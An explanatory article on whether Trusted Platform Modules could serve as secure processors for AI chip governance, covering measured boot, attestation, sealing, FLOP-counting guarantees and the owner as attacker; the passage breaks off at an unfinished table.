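# Trusted Platform Modules as Off-the-Shelf Secure Processors for AI Hardware Governance

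## What is a Trusted Platform Module, and why would anyone use one to govern AI chips?

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor that stores cryptographic keys, keeps a record of the software a computer has started, and signs statements about that record. Manufacturers build it to a public standard, and most modern personal computers and many servers have one. Its best-known use is protecting the key that decrypts a Windows laptop's disk, so that a thief cannot read the files.

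Researchers in AI governance are interested in TPMs because they want data-centre hardware that can give outsiders trustworthy evidence of how its owner has used it, or that stops working when the owner breaks an agreement. Both uses require a secret key that the computer's own software cannot copy, which a TPM provides for about a dollar. It is much less clear whether a TPM meets enough of the other requirements.

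### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the functions that TPMs use, produces 256 bits whether the input is a single word or an entire operating system. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint. An inspector can compare a program's hash with a list of approved hashes, and an altered copy of an approved program will not match.

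A public-key signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed since it was signed. A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed that exact message, not that the message is true.

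Someone checking a signature also needs to know whose key made it. A certificate is a signed statement, from a party they already trust, that a given public key belongs to a given person or device. TPM makers can put a long-lived key pair, called the endorsement key, in each chip and sign a certificate for it. Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM* explains that this certificate lets a distant computer distinguish a real TPM from malicious software that imitates one.

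### What is inside the chip

The classic TPM is a single chip on a slow connection to the rest of the computer. The Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), which laboratories use to evaluate TPMs for personal computers, describes a miniature computer with its own processor, working memory, read-only memory and flash memory. The chip also has a handful of functions built around these parts.

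A TPM generates and stores cryptographic keys. It derives its top-level keys from large secret numbers called primary seeds, which stay inside the chip. The chip has little room for other keys, so it encrypts them and passes them to the computer, which can store them on an ordinary disk. When software needs a key, it loads the encrypted copy back into the TPM, which decrypts it internally. The computer can therefore store a practically unlimited number of keys without ever holding one in readable form in its main memory. The TPM also has a random number generator, which makes its keys hard to predict, and a cryptographic engine for hashing, encrypting and signing.

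A TPM has a small non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. It can hold certificates, short pieces of data, and counters that software can raise but never lower. Space is scarce, and Dave Challener, who helped design the first TPMs, compares it to "oceanfront property" in the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025). Challener also recalls that the designers could not put a battery in the chip. A TPM can measure time while it has power, but it has no calendar. For it to enforce an expiry date, the current date has to be supplied from outside in a form the TPM can check.

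Finally, the platform configuration registers (PCRs) record what the computer has started. Software cannot set a PCR to a value of its choice. It can only extend the register, which means the TPM hashes the old value together with a new entry and stores the result. The value therefore depends on every entry and on their order, so a program that runs later cannot remove the trace of one that ran earlier. Restarting the computer clears the registers. The TPM can sign their values in a statement called a quote. It can also seal a secret, releasing it only when the registers hold particular values.

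### A passive device

A TPM acts only when firmware or the operating system sends it a command from the fixed list in the standard, and it then returns a response. The Trusted Computing Group calls it, in the same profile, "a passive device controlled by the software running on the computer system". Customers cannot load their own programs into it. The chip runs its maker's firmware and accepts a replacement only after checking that the replacement is authentic. It also cannot observe the main processor. Its PCRs reflect whatever hashes the software sent, so it matters that the first piece of software in the sequence reports hashes accurately.

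A TPM also cannot stop the computer. People have misunderstood this for over twenty years. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, wrote in an early critique that the chip "takes charge" as a PC starts and checks each stage before allowing it to run. Safford (2002), an IBM researcher, denied this in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, writing that the chip "does not and cannot control execution". The Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the standard, is also imprecise on this point. In *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* (2025), it claims that the computer will not boot if the measurements are wrong.

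BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, creates a key in the TPM that works only when the PCRs show the expected start-up sequence. If a thief starts a stolen laptop from a USB stick with another operating system on it, the laptop still starts, but the PCRs hold different values. The TPM then returns an error when asked to use the key, and the disk stays unreadable. This protection works because the thief wants something that only the TPM can unlock. For a TPM to halt an AI chip, the chip must likewise be built so that it cannot run without something the TPM holds.

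### History and spread

In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) to agree on a common security chip for the PC. By October 2002, according to Safford, IBM had been shipping its own chip, the Embedded Security Subsystem, in desktop and ThinkPad computers for over two years. It was essentially a smart card chip soldered to the main board to save the price of cards and readers. The Trusted Computing Group replaced the alliance in 2003. eWEEK reported at the time that the new group planned to take over the alliance's specifications and had invited all 200 alliance members to join.

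The newly formed Trusted Computing Group published TPM 1.2 in 2003, and it became an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, in May 2009, according to the group's history of the chip. TPM 2.0 followed, with drafts from 2013 and an ISO edition in 2015. It allows a wider choice of cryptographic algorithms and, more usefully for governance, lets the creator of a key combine several conditions for its use, such as a password, particular PCR values and a signature from a third party. According to the group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), the current version, from March 2026, adds two algorithms intended to withstand quantum computers, and one of them can be used for endorsement keys. Chips already in use mostly depend on the older algorithms.

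Computer Weekly's *TCG releases TPM 2 specification for improved security* noted that many new computers had carried a TPM since 2006, but few enterprises had made it part of their security strategy. That changed when Microsoft made TPM 2.0 a minimum requirement for Windows 11 (*Find Windows 11 specs, features, and computer requirements*) and ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025. Estimates of the number of devices with TPMs are rough. The Trusted Computing Group reported over two billion in August 2025, but in a press release the following March it cited only "more than a billion" devices with any of its technologies.

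A TPM costs about one dollar and draws about a tenth of a watt, according to *Protecting IoT Ecosystems and AI*, a slide presentation by NVIDIA architect Stremlau on behalf of the group. Both are negligible for an AI accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

### Discrete, integrated, firmware and virtual TPMs

"TPM" refers to a set of commands and behaviours, which manufacturers implement in several forms. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the circuit board, such as Infineon's OPTIGA SLB 9670. An integrated TPM is security hardware inside a larger, multipurpose chip. Microsoft's Pluton, which AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build into some of their processors, can serve as one. A firmware TPM has no hardware of its own and runs as code in a protected area of the main processor or its supporting chips. Intel's version, Platform Trust Technology, runs inside the company's management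 engine, according to *TALUS* (2023), a paper on combining TPMs with other protected environments. AMD's version is called fTPM. A virtual TPM is software that a cloud provider runs for each rented virtual machine, and Google's Shielded VM service includes one.

All types of TPM accept much the same commands, but their protection differs greatly. The Trusted Computing Group ranks discrete chips highest because their makers design and test them to resist tampering. It describes integrated TPMs as resistant to software bugs but not specifically designed to resist tampering, and says the processor's protected area isolates firmware TPMs. This ranking doesn't account for the wiring between the TPM and the processor. A discrete chip communicates with the processor over exposed connections on the board that can be tapped, while integrated and firmware TPMs have no such connections.

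Virtual TPMs have a weakness when used for governance, because whoever runs the host machine also runs the virtual TPM. A cloud company's signed statement about its own data centre would therefore depend on software the company controls, unless further hardware was used to verify it. A customer who already trusts the company may accept this, but a regulator checking on the company should not.

### Two governance guarantees

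A governance guarantee is a claim about the past or future use of AI chips that outsiders can check or that the hardware enforces. A government might accept limits on AI development if it could be sure that its rivals were following them, but no state wants foreign inspectors reading its training code. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore propose that the hardware check compliance and disclose only the result.

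A developer might promise to keep a training run below some amount of computing, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). In the scheme of Petrie and colleagues, each AI chip sits beside a guarantee processor, which can be audited and can follow the chip's work. The processors count the operations, combine their counts across the whole cluster, and sign a statement that the model took less than X FLOP to train. An outside party can check the signature without learning the exact total, the data or the design of the model. Such a statement would have been useful under a US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government of training runs above a threshold. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

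The other example is a chip that needs an active licence to operate. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlines a version called offline licensing, in which the chip uses up its licence as it computes. A meter tracks the work, and when the licensed amount is complete, the chip slows down or switches off until its owner obtains another licence. To show how this could counter smuggling, CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. If those chips had needed licences, they would have run until the licences ran out, and the exporter could then have declined to renew them.

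A signed report can reveal a problem, but the machine keeps running and someone else has to decide what to do, whereas an operating licence can restrict the machine directly. An earlier CNAS study, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), treats the two as complementary and would use operating licences against, among others, owners who refuse to take part in legally required verification.

### Why start from a TPM

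A TPM is an existing part that can do several of the jobs that support AI chip governance. It can hold the key that signs the report, attest to the software that produced the count, and store a number that nobody can decrease. It does not count operations or switch anything off. CNAS argues that much of what on-chip governance requires is already in wide use, and gives the TPM as an example because many multiplayer games now rely on it to catch cheats. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering companion to the overview above, mentions TPM-type cryptoprocessors as parts that could meet a minimal version of its requirements.

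Much of the appeal of TPMs is that they could save time. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding purpose-built circuits to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers begin serious work. Petrie and Aarne also call for hardware to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this decade. With 2027 about to begin, custom circuits would miss that date even on the shortest estimate, which makes a standard part that factories already mass-produce more attractive.

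Using existing security hardware can get an off-switch into use sooner, but it can also make the off-switch less secure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) follows an earlier proposal by the same team to make an off-switch from the security hardware already in AI chips, as the fastest way to get one into use. The team still sees a place for that design in the near term. For more security, the team would embed thousands of small security blocks throughout each new chip, because a sophisticated physical attack on the earlier version might need to defeat only a single point.

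### The owner as attacker

The designers of the TPM wanted to protect a computer's owner from thieves and writers of malicious software. Microsoft states that TPMs were originally meant to benefit "a platform's owner and users", but adds that newer versions can also protect the hardware.

Early critics feared that film studios and software companies would use the chip to control what people did on their own machines, a practice known as digital rights management. Safford, giving personal views rather than IBM's, replied that the chip would be poor at this. It protected the user's data "from external attack, not from attack by the owner", which was "a much harder problem". Safford wrote that rights management would need far more tamper resistance, "since you don't trust the owner". The chips of 2002 had no special protection against a laboratory that measured their power consumption, radio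 emissions or timing to work out a key.

A regulator or treaty partner who relies on a chip in somebody else's data centre is in the same position as a film studio that relies on copy protection in a customer's player. The owner lawfully possesses the machine, fully controls its software, and has as much time as an attack requires. An owner with ten thousand identical servers can also destroy a few dozen while practising. A laptop thief has none of these advantages and usually can't get help from the manufacturer.

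A thief needs the TPM intact because it is the only route to the data, whereas an AI company may benefit from destroying it if the accelerators keep working, because the company would then be unable to sign reports. In the early days, being easy to disable was a selling point. Safford reassured one critic that the owner of IBM's version could unplug the small board it sat on, which would clear all its keys, or switch it off in the start-up settings. In AI governance, the same freedom would let a company escape the guarantee. A designer can prevent this only by arranging for the AI chip to stop, or for somebody to notice, when the TPM stops responding.

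Safford's description is 24 years old and no longer holds for the chip itself. The Trusted Computing Group's 2025 profile lists physical interference, by an attacker who "may be a hostile user", among the threats a TPM must counter. To be certified under the profile, a chip must withstand attackers of "moderate" potential, which evaluators rate by expertise, time and equipment. Makers can seek a higher grade, but the profile does not require it. The certificate covers only the TPM, not the board around it, the wires, the main processor or the accelerator, all of which the machine's owner can reach.

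Game companies already use TPMs to catch cheating by the owners of the machines that contain them, so there is a precedent for using a TPM against a machine's owner. But a cheating player has a modest budget and little at stake. CNAS warns that commercial security features of this sort are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that the attacker could be an ordinary company evading a regulation as well as a foreign enemy. Some proposals require more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for tamper protection against well-resourced actors, potentially including states, and Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that even a highly motivated state could not open undetected.

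## How does a TPM prove what software a machine has started?

A regulator can trust a signed report that a training run stayed under its FLOP limit only if it can trust the program that counted the FLOPs, and the machine's owner can replace that program. The regulator therefore needs evidence of which program was running, and a TPM can supply part of it. During measured boot, the computer records each piece of software in the PCRs before running it. During remote attestation, the TPM signs the PCR values and sends them to a verifier, who compares them with the values an approved machine would have recorded.

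### Measured boot

When a computer starts or restarts, its main processor begins executing code at a fixed address. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) requires the TPM to reset at the same moment and at no other time, so that the PCRs hold their starting values when this code runs. (An attacker with access to the circuit board can break this rule, as Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, showed on two computers.)

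Nothing runs before this first code, called the core root of trust for measurement, so nothing can measure it. A remote verifier cannot check it and has to rely on the computer's manufacturer to protect it. The manufacturer can put the code in read-only memory. Alternatively, *A Practical Guide to TPM 2.0*, by Arthur and Challener, explains that the manufacturer can have the existing code check a signature before it accepts an update.

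From then on, each program must measure the next one before handing over control, which means hashing it and having the TPM extend a PCR with the result. The order matters because a malicious program can send the TPM false hashes once it is running, but by then the previous program has already recorded the malicious program's hash.

On a PC, the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. The first code sends the TPM its start-up command, records its own version in PCR 0, measures the rest of the firmware into the same register, and runs it.
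2. The firmware records its settings in PCR 1 and any additional drivers it loads in PCR 2.
3. The firmware measures the boot loader, the program that finds and starts the operating system, into PCR 4. The disk's partition table goes into PCR 5.
4. The firmware extends a separator value to mark the end of its own control, and the boot loader takes over.
5. The boot loader measures the core of the operating system, the kernel, and starts it. On the Linux machines that Dave, Wiseman and Safford (2021), in *SEDAT*, describe, this stage uses PCRs 8 and 9.
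6. The kernel can continue the chain. Linux has a component for this, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which extends PCR 10 as it loads further software.

PCR 7 records the state of Secure Boot, which is a separate feature from measured boot. Under Secure Boot, the firmware runs a boot loader only if it has an approved signature, whereas measured boot records the software that starts but doesn't block any of it.

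If the first code cannot start the TPM, a later program might start it instead and fill the empty registers with false measurements. The specification therefore requires the firmware to make the TPM inaccessible until the next power cycle, or else disable or reboot the machine. A manufacturer may let the owner turn measurement off. If the owner does so, the firmware must disable the TPM, and the machine cannot produce an acceptable quote.

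Some processors can begin a second chain of measurements without a restart. The processor itself measures a chosen piece of code, protects the memory that holds it, and records the result in PCRs that only this procedure can reset. A verifier can therefore trust the new chain without trusting the firmware and drivers that started the machine.

### PCR arithmetic

A TPM updates a PCR by one rule:

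PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, m is the new measurement, and || means that the TPM joins the old value and the measurement end to end before hashing them. Most PCRs start at zero, so after three measurements such a register holds H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃).

Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so this simplified example uses a two-digit number for every measurement and PCR value. To extend the register, the TPM writes the measurement after the old value to make a four-digit number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the approved firmware measures 12, the boot loader 45 and the kernel 78. The table compares the approved sequence with one that has an altered boot loader measuring 46, and one in which the firmware and boot loader are swapped.

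| | Approved sequence | Altered boot loader | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| After first measurement | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 | 0045 → 45 |
| After second measurement | 1245 → 81 | 1246 → 82 | 4512 → 50 |
| After third measurement | 8178 → 30 | 8278 → 33 | 5078 → 34 |

Only the approved sequence ends at 30. The kernel is the same in all three sequences, but measuring it cannot bring the register back to the approved value.

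Unlike SHA-256, the toy hash makes it easy for an altered boot loader to hide the tampering. The boot loader measures the kernel, so it can send the TPM any number. If it sends 75 instead of 78, the register goes from 82 to 30 (8275 → 30), the same value as after an untampered boot. Anyone can find 75 with a little algebra. For SHA-256, the best known method is to try values, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

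### The event log

A PCR value on its own is hard to interpret. If a verifier expects 30 and receives 33, it can tell that something differed, but not what. Sometimes there is no single expected value, because a busy operating system may load the same hundred programs in a different order each time.

The computer therefore keeps an event log in ordinary memory or on disk. Each entry gives the PCR, the hash that went into it, and a description such as a file name. The log needs no protection because a verifier can check it by replaying it. The verifier starts from the PCR's initial value, extends it with each logged hash in order, and compares the result with the value the TPM signed. In the toy example, someone hiding the altered boot loader might edit the log to read 12, 45, 78. Replaying that log gives 30, but the TPM reports 33, so the verifier rejects the log.

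If the values match, the hashes in the log are the ones the TPM received, in the order it received them. The verifier can then judge each entry separately. Only the hashes are protected this way. Arthur and Challener point out that the file name in a Linux log entry is an untrusted hint, so a verifier should look up the hash and ignore the name.

### Remote attestation

Sfyrakis and Gross (2020), in *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*, divide attestation into three stages, which they call challenge, attest and verify. With a TPM, the exchange goes like this:

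1. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, which is a random number that it has never used before, and names the PCRs it wants to see.
2. Software on the machine passes both to the TPM with a request for a quote.
3. The TPM hashes the selected PCRs together, puts the result in a short data structure with the nonce, and signs it with an attestation key.
4. The machine returns the signed quote, the individual PCR values, the event log, and a certificate for the attestation key.
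5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and checks that the PCR values produce the hash in the quote.
6. The verifier replays the log and compares its entries with reference values, the known hashes of software it accepts.

Without the nonce, an owner could save a quote made while the machine was running approved software and send it again whenever somebody asked for one.

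The quote also contains the TPM's firmware version and a count of its resets. Arthur and Challener illustrate the count's use with a machine that handles financial transactions and a monitor that requests a quote every 15 minutes. Between two quotes, an attacker restarts the machine with compromised software, makes an unauthorised transaction, and restarts it with the approved software. Both quotes show the same PCR values, but the reset count has risen by two. TPM 1.2 quotes didn't include this count, so the monitor would have missed the attack. An AI company could use the same method to run an unreported job between inspections, so a regulator would need to track the count and ask about every unexplained restart.

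The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) prevents the owner, who controls the software that talks to the TPM, from writing a false quote and having the TPM sign it. It restricts attestation keys to signing hashes that the TPM has computed itself. Every genuine quote begins with a fixed marker. When software gives the TPM outside data to hash for signing, the TPM checks whether the data begins with that marker. If it does, the TPM does not issue the ticket needed to sign the hash with the attestation key. The verifier must check that the marker is in the quote. Attestation keys can also use ML-DSA, one of the two quantum-resistant algorithms that the Trusted Computing Group added in March 2026.

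### Connecting the attestation key to a genuine TPM

This proof depends on the attestation key being inside a real TPM, because a program could generate its own key pair and use it to sign fake quotes. The TPM's maker has certified only the endorsement key, so the attestation key needs a verifiable link to the endorsement key.

TPM makers usually make the endorsement key a decryption key, which cannot sign anything. This rules out the simplest way to link it to the attestation key, which would be for the endorsement key to sign the attestation key. They did this to protect privacy, because if one permanent key signed all the others, any two websites could compare signatures and discover that they had the same visitor.

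The standard solution is credential activation, in which a certificate authority tests whether one TPM holds both keys:

1. The machine sends the authority its endorsement certificate and the public part of the new attestation key, including the key's attributes, such as whether it can ever leave the TPM.
2. The authority traces the endorsement certificate back to the TPM's maker and decides whether the attributes are acceptable.
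3. The authority chooses a random seed and a secret. It encrypts the seed with the public endorsement key. It then derives further keys from the seed and the attestation key's name, which is a hash of that key's public part and attributes, and uses them to encrypt the secret and protect it against changes.
4. The TPM decrypts the seed, works out the name of the attestation key that it actually has loaded, and derives the same keys. If everything matches, it releases the secret.
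5. The machine sends back the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

A program that only imitates a TPM fails because it cannot decrypt the seed. An owner with a real TPM who submits a different attestation key, or the right key with false attributes, fails because the name is different, and so the keys derived from it are different too.

The authority learns which attestation key belongs to which TPM. This is a risk for home users, who have to trust the authority not to disclose this information. A regulator who wants to know which servers have reported would find it useful, and could run the authority itself or choose who does.

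### Direct anonymous attestation

Privacy groups complained that hardly anyone was running the certificate authorities this arrangement depended on. In response, according to Arthur and Challener, TPM 1.2 added direct anonymous attestation, which does not need an authority that can trace the keys. It is based on group signatures, which show that some member of a group signed a message without revealing which one.

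A TPM joins the group once by proving to an issuer that it is genuine, and receives a credential for a secret that stays inside the chip. When it signs later, it proves that it has a valid credential without showing it. The verifier learns that a genuine TPM made the signature, but neither the verifier nor the issuer can tell which one.

Complete anonymity would be a problem for AI governance. A company with 10,000 servers could use one compliant machine to sign for all of them, and the verifier would see 10,000 valid signatures. With direct anonymous attestation, the verifier can address this by specifying a label. All signatures that one TPM makes under that label are then recognisably from the same chip, although nobody can tell which chip it is. A treaty partner could use this to count distinct TPMs without learning the data centre's layout. However, Sfyrakis and Gross describe privacy-preserving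 attestation with TPMs as complex and difficult to deploy in large networks.

### Sealing a secret to PCR values

Attestation needs another party to read the quote and act on it. With sealing, the TPM itself checks the PCRs against a policy, which lists the values they must have, before it releases a secret. The check does not use the event log, so it can only pass or fail.

BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, shows why the choice of registers matters. Werling and colleagues report that by default it seals the disk's master key to PCRs 7 and 11. PCR 7 holds the Secure Boot state, including the certificate used to verify the boot loader. Starting Linux from a USB stick changes this value because Secure Boot verifies Linux boot loaders with a different Microsoft certificate. PCR 11 is still at its starting value when Windows requests the key. Windows extends PCR 11 as soon as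 it has the key, so the TPM will not release the key again in that session.

Sealing to the current PCR values assumes that the machine is clean. If malicious software was already there, its measurement becomes part of the approved state. Arthur and Challener suggest that a less trusting company should calculate the PCR values in advance, on a more trustworthy machine, from a standard disk image. A regulator who expects the owner to cheat would have to do the same.

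Once the TPM releases a sealed secret, the secret is in the computer's main memory, where the TPM can no longer control it. It is often safer to keep a key inside the TPM and allow its use only when the PCRs hold the expected values. A key for signing FLOP reports could be restricted this way, so that it would sign only on a machine that had started the approved counting program. This would be stronger than using an ordinary attestation key, which can sign any number that any program on the machine submits, as long as the data does not look like a quote.

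### What a valid quote leaves open

A quote describes programs as they were when the machine loaded them. If an attacker later exploits a bug to change the counting program in memory, the change does not extend any PCR, so a new quote still shows the approved values. The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurement may date from a restart three months ago. Security engineers call this load-time assurance, as opposed to run-time assurance, which would cover how the program behaves as it runs. The difference is large for a training run that lasts months. Frequent restarts would shorten the time between measurement and quote, but they would interrupt the work, and an attacker could exploit the same bug again afterwards.

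Someone also has to examine the approved program, because a matching hash only identifies it and does not show whether it is any good. Arthur and Challener write that the TPM "never passes judgment on the measurements". If the approved counting program fails to count some kinds of operation, every machine that runs it will report a wrong total even though its quote is valid.

Finally, a quote covers only what has been measured. According to Arthur and Challener, Linux's IMA typically measures libraries and programs that run with full privileges during start-up, but not ordinary user applications. A training job may well go unmeasured unless the administrator extends the policy. Servers also contain separate small computers, such as the management controller that lets staff restart a machine remotely. The Trusted Computing Group's firmware specification treats these as separate platforms,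 outside the main processor's chain of measurements. It has another procedure for measuring attached devices, which would be needed to cover an AI accelerator's firmware.

### Keeping the reference values current

The cryptographic checks in attestation are relatively easy. Arthur and Challener say the hardest step is comparing the machine's software with a list of approved software, because this may require the cooperation of every company whose software is on the machine.

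Updating a program changes its hash. An organisation that checks its machines against a list of approved hashes must add the new hash before the update arrives, or patched machines will fail the check. It must eventually remove the old hash, because patches usually fix a flaw in the old version. If it removes the old hash too early, machines still waiting for the update will fail. The Trusted Computing Group treats the order of firmware measurements as mostly advisory and expects it to vary even between models from the same manufacturer, so each model may also need its own set of firmware values.

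Software makers can help by publishing reference integrity manifests, which are signed lists of the measurements their products should produce. Dave and colleagues reported in 2021 that none of four existing open-source tools, from the US National Security Agency, IBM, Google and an academic project, covered hardware, firmware and software together. They built a prototype verifier designed to check both firmware and Linux logs against reference integrity manifests. The firmware and Linux logs were awkward to use because they had different formats and no sequence numbers.

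Another approach is to record who signed a program instead of which program it was. BitLocker does this by default, at a very large scale. PCR 7 holds the certificate behind the boot loader instead of the boot loader's hash, so customers' disks still unlock when Microsoft sends out a new version under the same certificate. The drawback is that an old boot loader with a known flaw gives the same PCR 7 value as its replacement, unless the old one is on the firmware's list of forbidden programs. That may be acceptable for a laptop, but in AI governance it would mean that whoever holds the signing key decides what counts as approved, so the key could not belong to the company under inspection. The Trusted Computing Group notes that revoking particular versions often requires recording both the signer and the hash.

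TPM 2.0 offers a similar option for sealed secrets. The policy can name a trusted authority's public key instead of fixed PCR values, and the authority signs each new set of values it accepts. The secret doesn't have to be resealed after each update, but the authority has to keep reviewing and signing new values.

Thousands of servers in an AI data centre may be identical and need only one set of values, whereas an office full of assorted laptops would need many. But AI developers change their training code constantly and do not want outsiders to read it, and a hash is useful to a regulator only after someone the regulator trusts has inspected the program it was computed from. Approving every new version of the training software would be slow and intrusive. It would be more practical to approve a small counting program that rarely changes and to isolate it from everything else on the machine.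 The regulator would also have to approve the isolation software, because a flaw in it would let the training code alter the count.

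## What does a governance guarantee need, and how much of it does a TPM supply?

Running a counting program on its own processor can isolate it from the training software. Petrie and Aarne's design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) does this by placing a guarantee processor next to the AI chip and putting both in a secure enclosure. A standard TPM could do some of the guarantee processor's job. It can hold keys, sign, count and keep records, but it can't monitor an AI chip or run the programs that check the chip's work.

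### The flexHEG design

Petrie and Aarne set 25 design goals in six groups. Developers should be able to make guarantees about past and future work. The system should resist circumvention, accept updates only from authorised parties, contain no back doors, place little burden on developers, and be ready by 2027. As a rough guess, they would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary use, 5% if regulations demand it, and 20% if senior decision-makers are committed to the idea.

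The enclosure keeps the owner's tools away from the AI chip and the guarantee processor. How strong it must be depends on the guarantee. For a report about past work, the enclosure only needs to retain traces of tampering, because an inspector can find them later. A limit on future work needs an enclosure that disables the chip when somebody breaks in. Otherwise the owner could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip without the limit.

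The guarantee processor could observe the chip by reading its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model and intermediate results, or by following the instructions the chip receives. It could also monitor network traffic, read the chip's built-in performance counters, or measure the chip's power use. Power readings are hard to fake without physical changes, and an existing flexHEG prototype uses them.

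For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne would put a component called an interlock on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip. The interlock could inspect or block this traffic, and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. The verifier could then treat the AI chip largely as a black box. Petrie and Aarne think the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre, is the best part for an outside team to convert into an interlock.

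### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne work through one guarantee in detail, a count of the FLOP that went into a model. Thousands of accelerators contribute to a large training run and constantly exchange results, so each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
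2. Each interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its own count to zero. It raises the count as its accelerator works.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock sends the whole log along with the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators that are missing from its own log. For those already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each accelerator, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000.

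A developer could try to cheat by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data for a "new" run, so the interlock also logs a hash of any outside data. An auditor can vouch for data with that hash, or the rules can require proof that the data existed some months earlier. If the system stops every run at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposes a three-month delay, a developer who wants to reach 10²⁷ needs ten restarts, which take at least 30 months.

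The scheme assumes that each interlock has a count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. That count has to come from one of the measurements described above, and a TPM cannot make any of them.

### What the guarantee processor needs

According to Petrie and Aarne, the guarantee processor should ideally:

- be fast enough to recheck a sample of the AI chip's work;
- resist attacks on its software;
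- resist physical attacks that get through the enclosure;
- perform cryptography without leaking keys through its timing or power use, and preferably with signatures that a quantum computer could not forge;
- be open to audit by people who trust neither its designer nor its manufacturer;
- accept an update only if the required parties have authorised it;
- have a reliable real-time clock;
- have a secure random number generator.

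They add that several existing designs could meet "at least a minimal version of these requirements", "including a range of TPM cryptoprocessors". They don't specify which requirements a minimal version could drop. They also seem to use "TPM" loosely, because they cite Apple's guide to the Secure Enclave. The Secure Enclave is a security processor built into Apple's chips, which runs its own operating system and does not follow the TPM standard.

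Petrie and Aarne's remark also covers IP blocks, which are reusable circuit designs that a manufacturer can build into a larger chip. A manufacturer that licenses a security processor as an IP block may be able to write new firmware for it and wire it to the accelerator's memory, but the buyer of a finished TPM can do neither. The remark is therefore plausible for security processors in general, if the manufacturer helps. The table compares Petrie and Aarne's main requirements with what a standard TPM 2.0 provides.

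| Requirement | What a standard TPM 2.0 supplies |
|---|---|
| General-purpose logic | No. It runs its maker's firmware and answers a fixed set of commands. |
| Sight of the workload | No. It receives only what the computer's software sends. |
| Control of the AI chip | Not directly. It can withhold a key or secret that the chip needs. |
| Reliable time | Partly. It measures time while it has power, but does not know the date. |
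| Random numbers | Yes. |
| Signatures | Yes, with keys that stay inside the chip. |
| Authorised updates | Partly. It checks that firmware is authentic, but the maker alone decides what to sign. |
| Auditability | Partly. The standard is public and laboratories test the chips, but makers generally keep their designs secret. |
| Physical resistance | Partly. Certification covers attackers of "moderate" potential, and only the TPM itself. |
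| Quantum-safe cryptography | In the standard since March 2026, but not in most chips. |

The first two rows matter most. A TPM cannot run the FLOP-counting scheme because it lacks general-purpose logic, and even if it could, it cannot observe the workload whose operations it would need to count. A designer can work around some of the other gaps, for example by using an enclosure to protect the board around the TPM.

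The update requirement is harder to meet. Petrie and Aarne want several stakeholders to approve each change, so that no single government or company can rewrite the rules. But a TPM's maker can issue new firmware on its own, without a treaty partner's approval. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update every three months or else block the AI chip.

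Standardisation helps a little with auditability. Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them, and comparing the outputs. TPMs are cheap and several companies make them, so a server could carry two or three from different makers and a regulator could require a signature from each. A back door in one maker's chip would then not be enough to forge a report, though it might be enough to block one. Petrie and Aarne also warn that extra processors could give a saboteur more ways to stop the AI chip. The extra TPMs would not detect a false count, because they would all sign whatever number the same software gave them.

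### The performance gap

A discrete TPM commonly connects to the computer over a serial bus that carries one bit per clock cycle in each direction, or about 4.1 MB/s each way at 33 MHz. The table compares this with Petrie and Aarne's figures for an H100, an NVIDIA AI chip from the generation before Blackwell. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection between accelerators, and PCIe is the slower connection that leads to the wider network.

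| H100 connection | Data rate | Compared with the TPM's bus | Time to send one second of traffic to the TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
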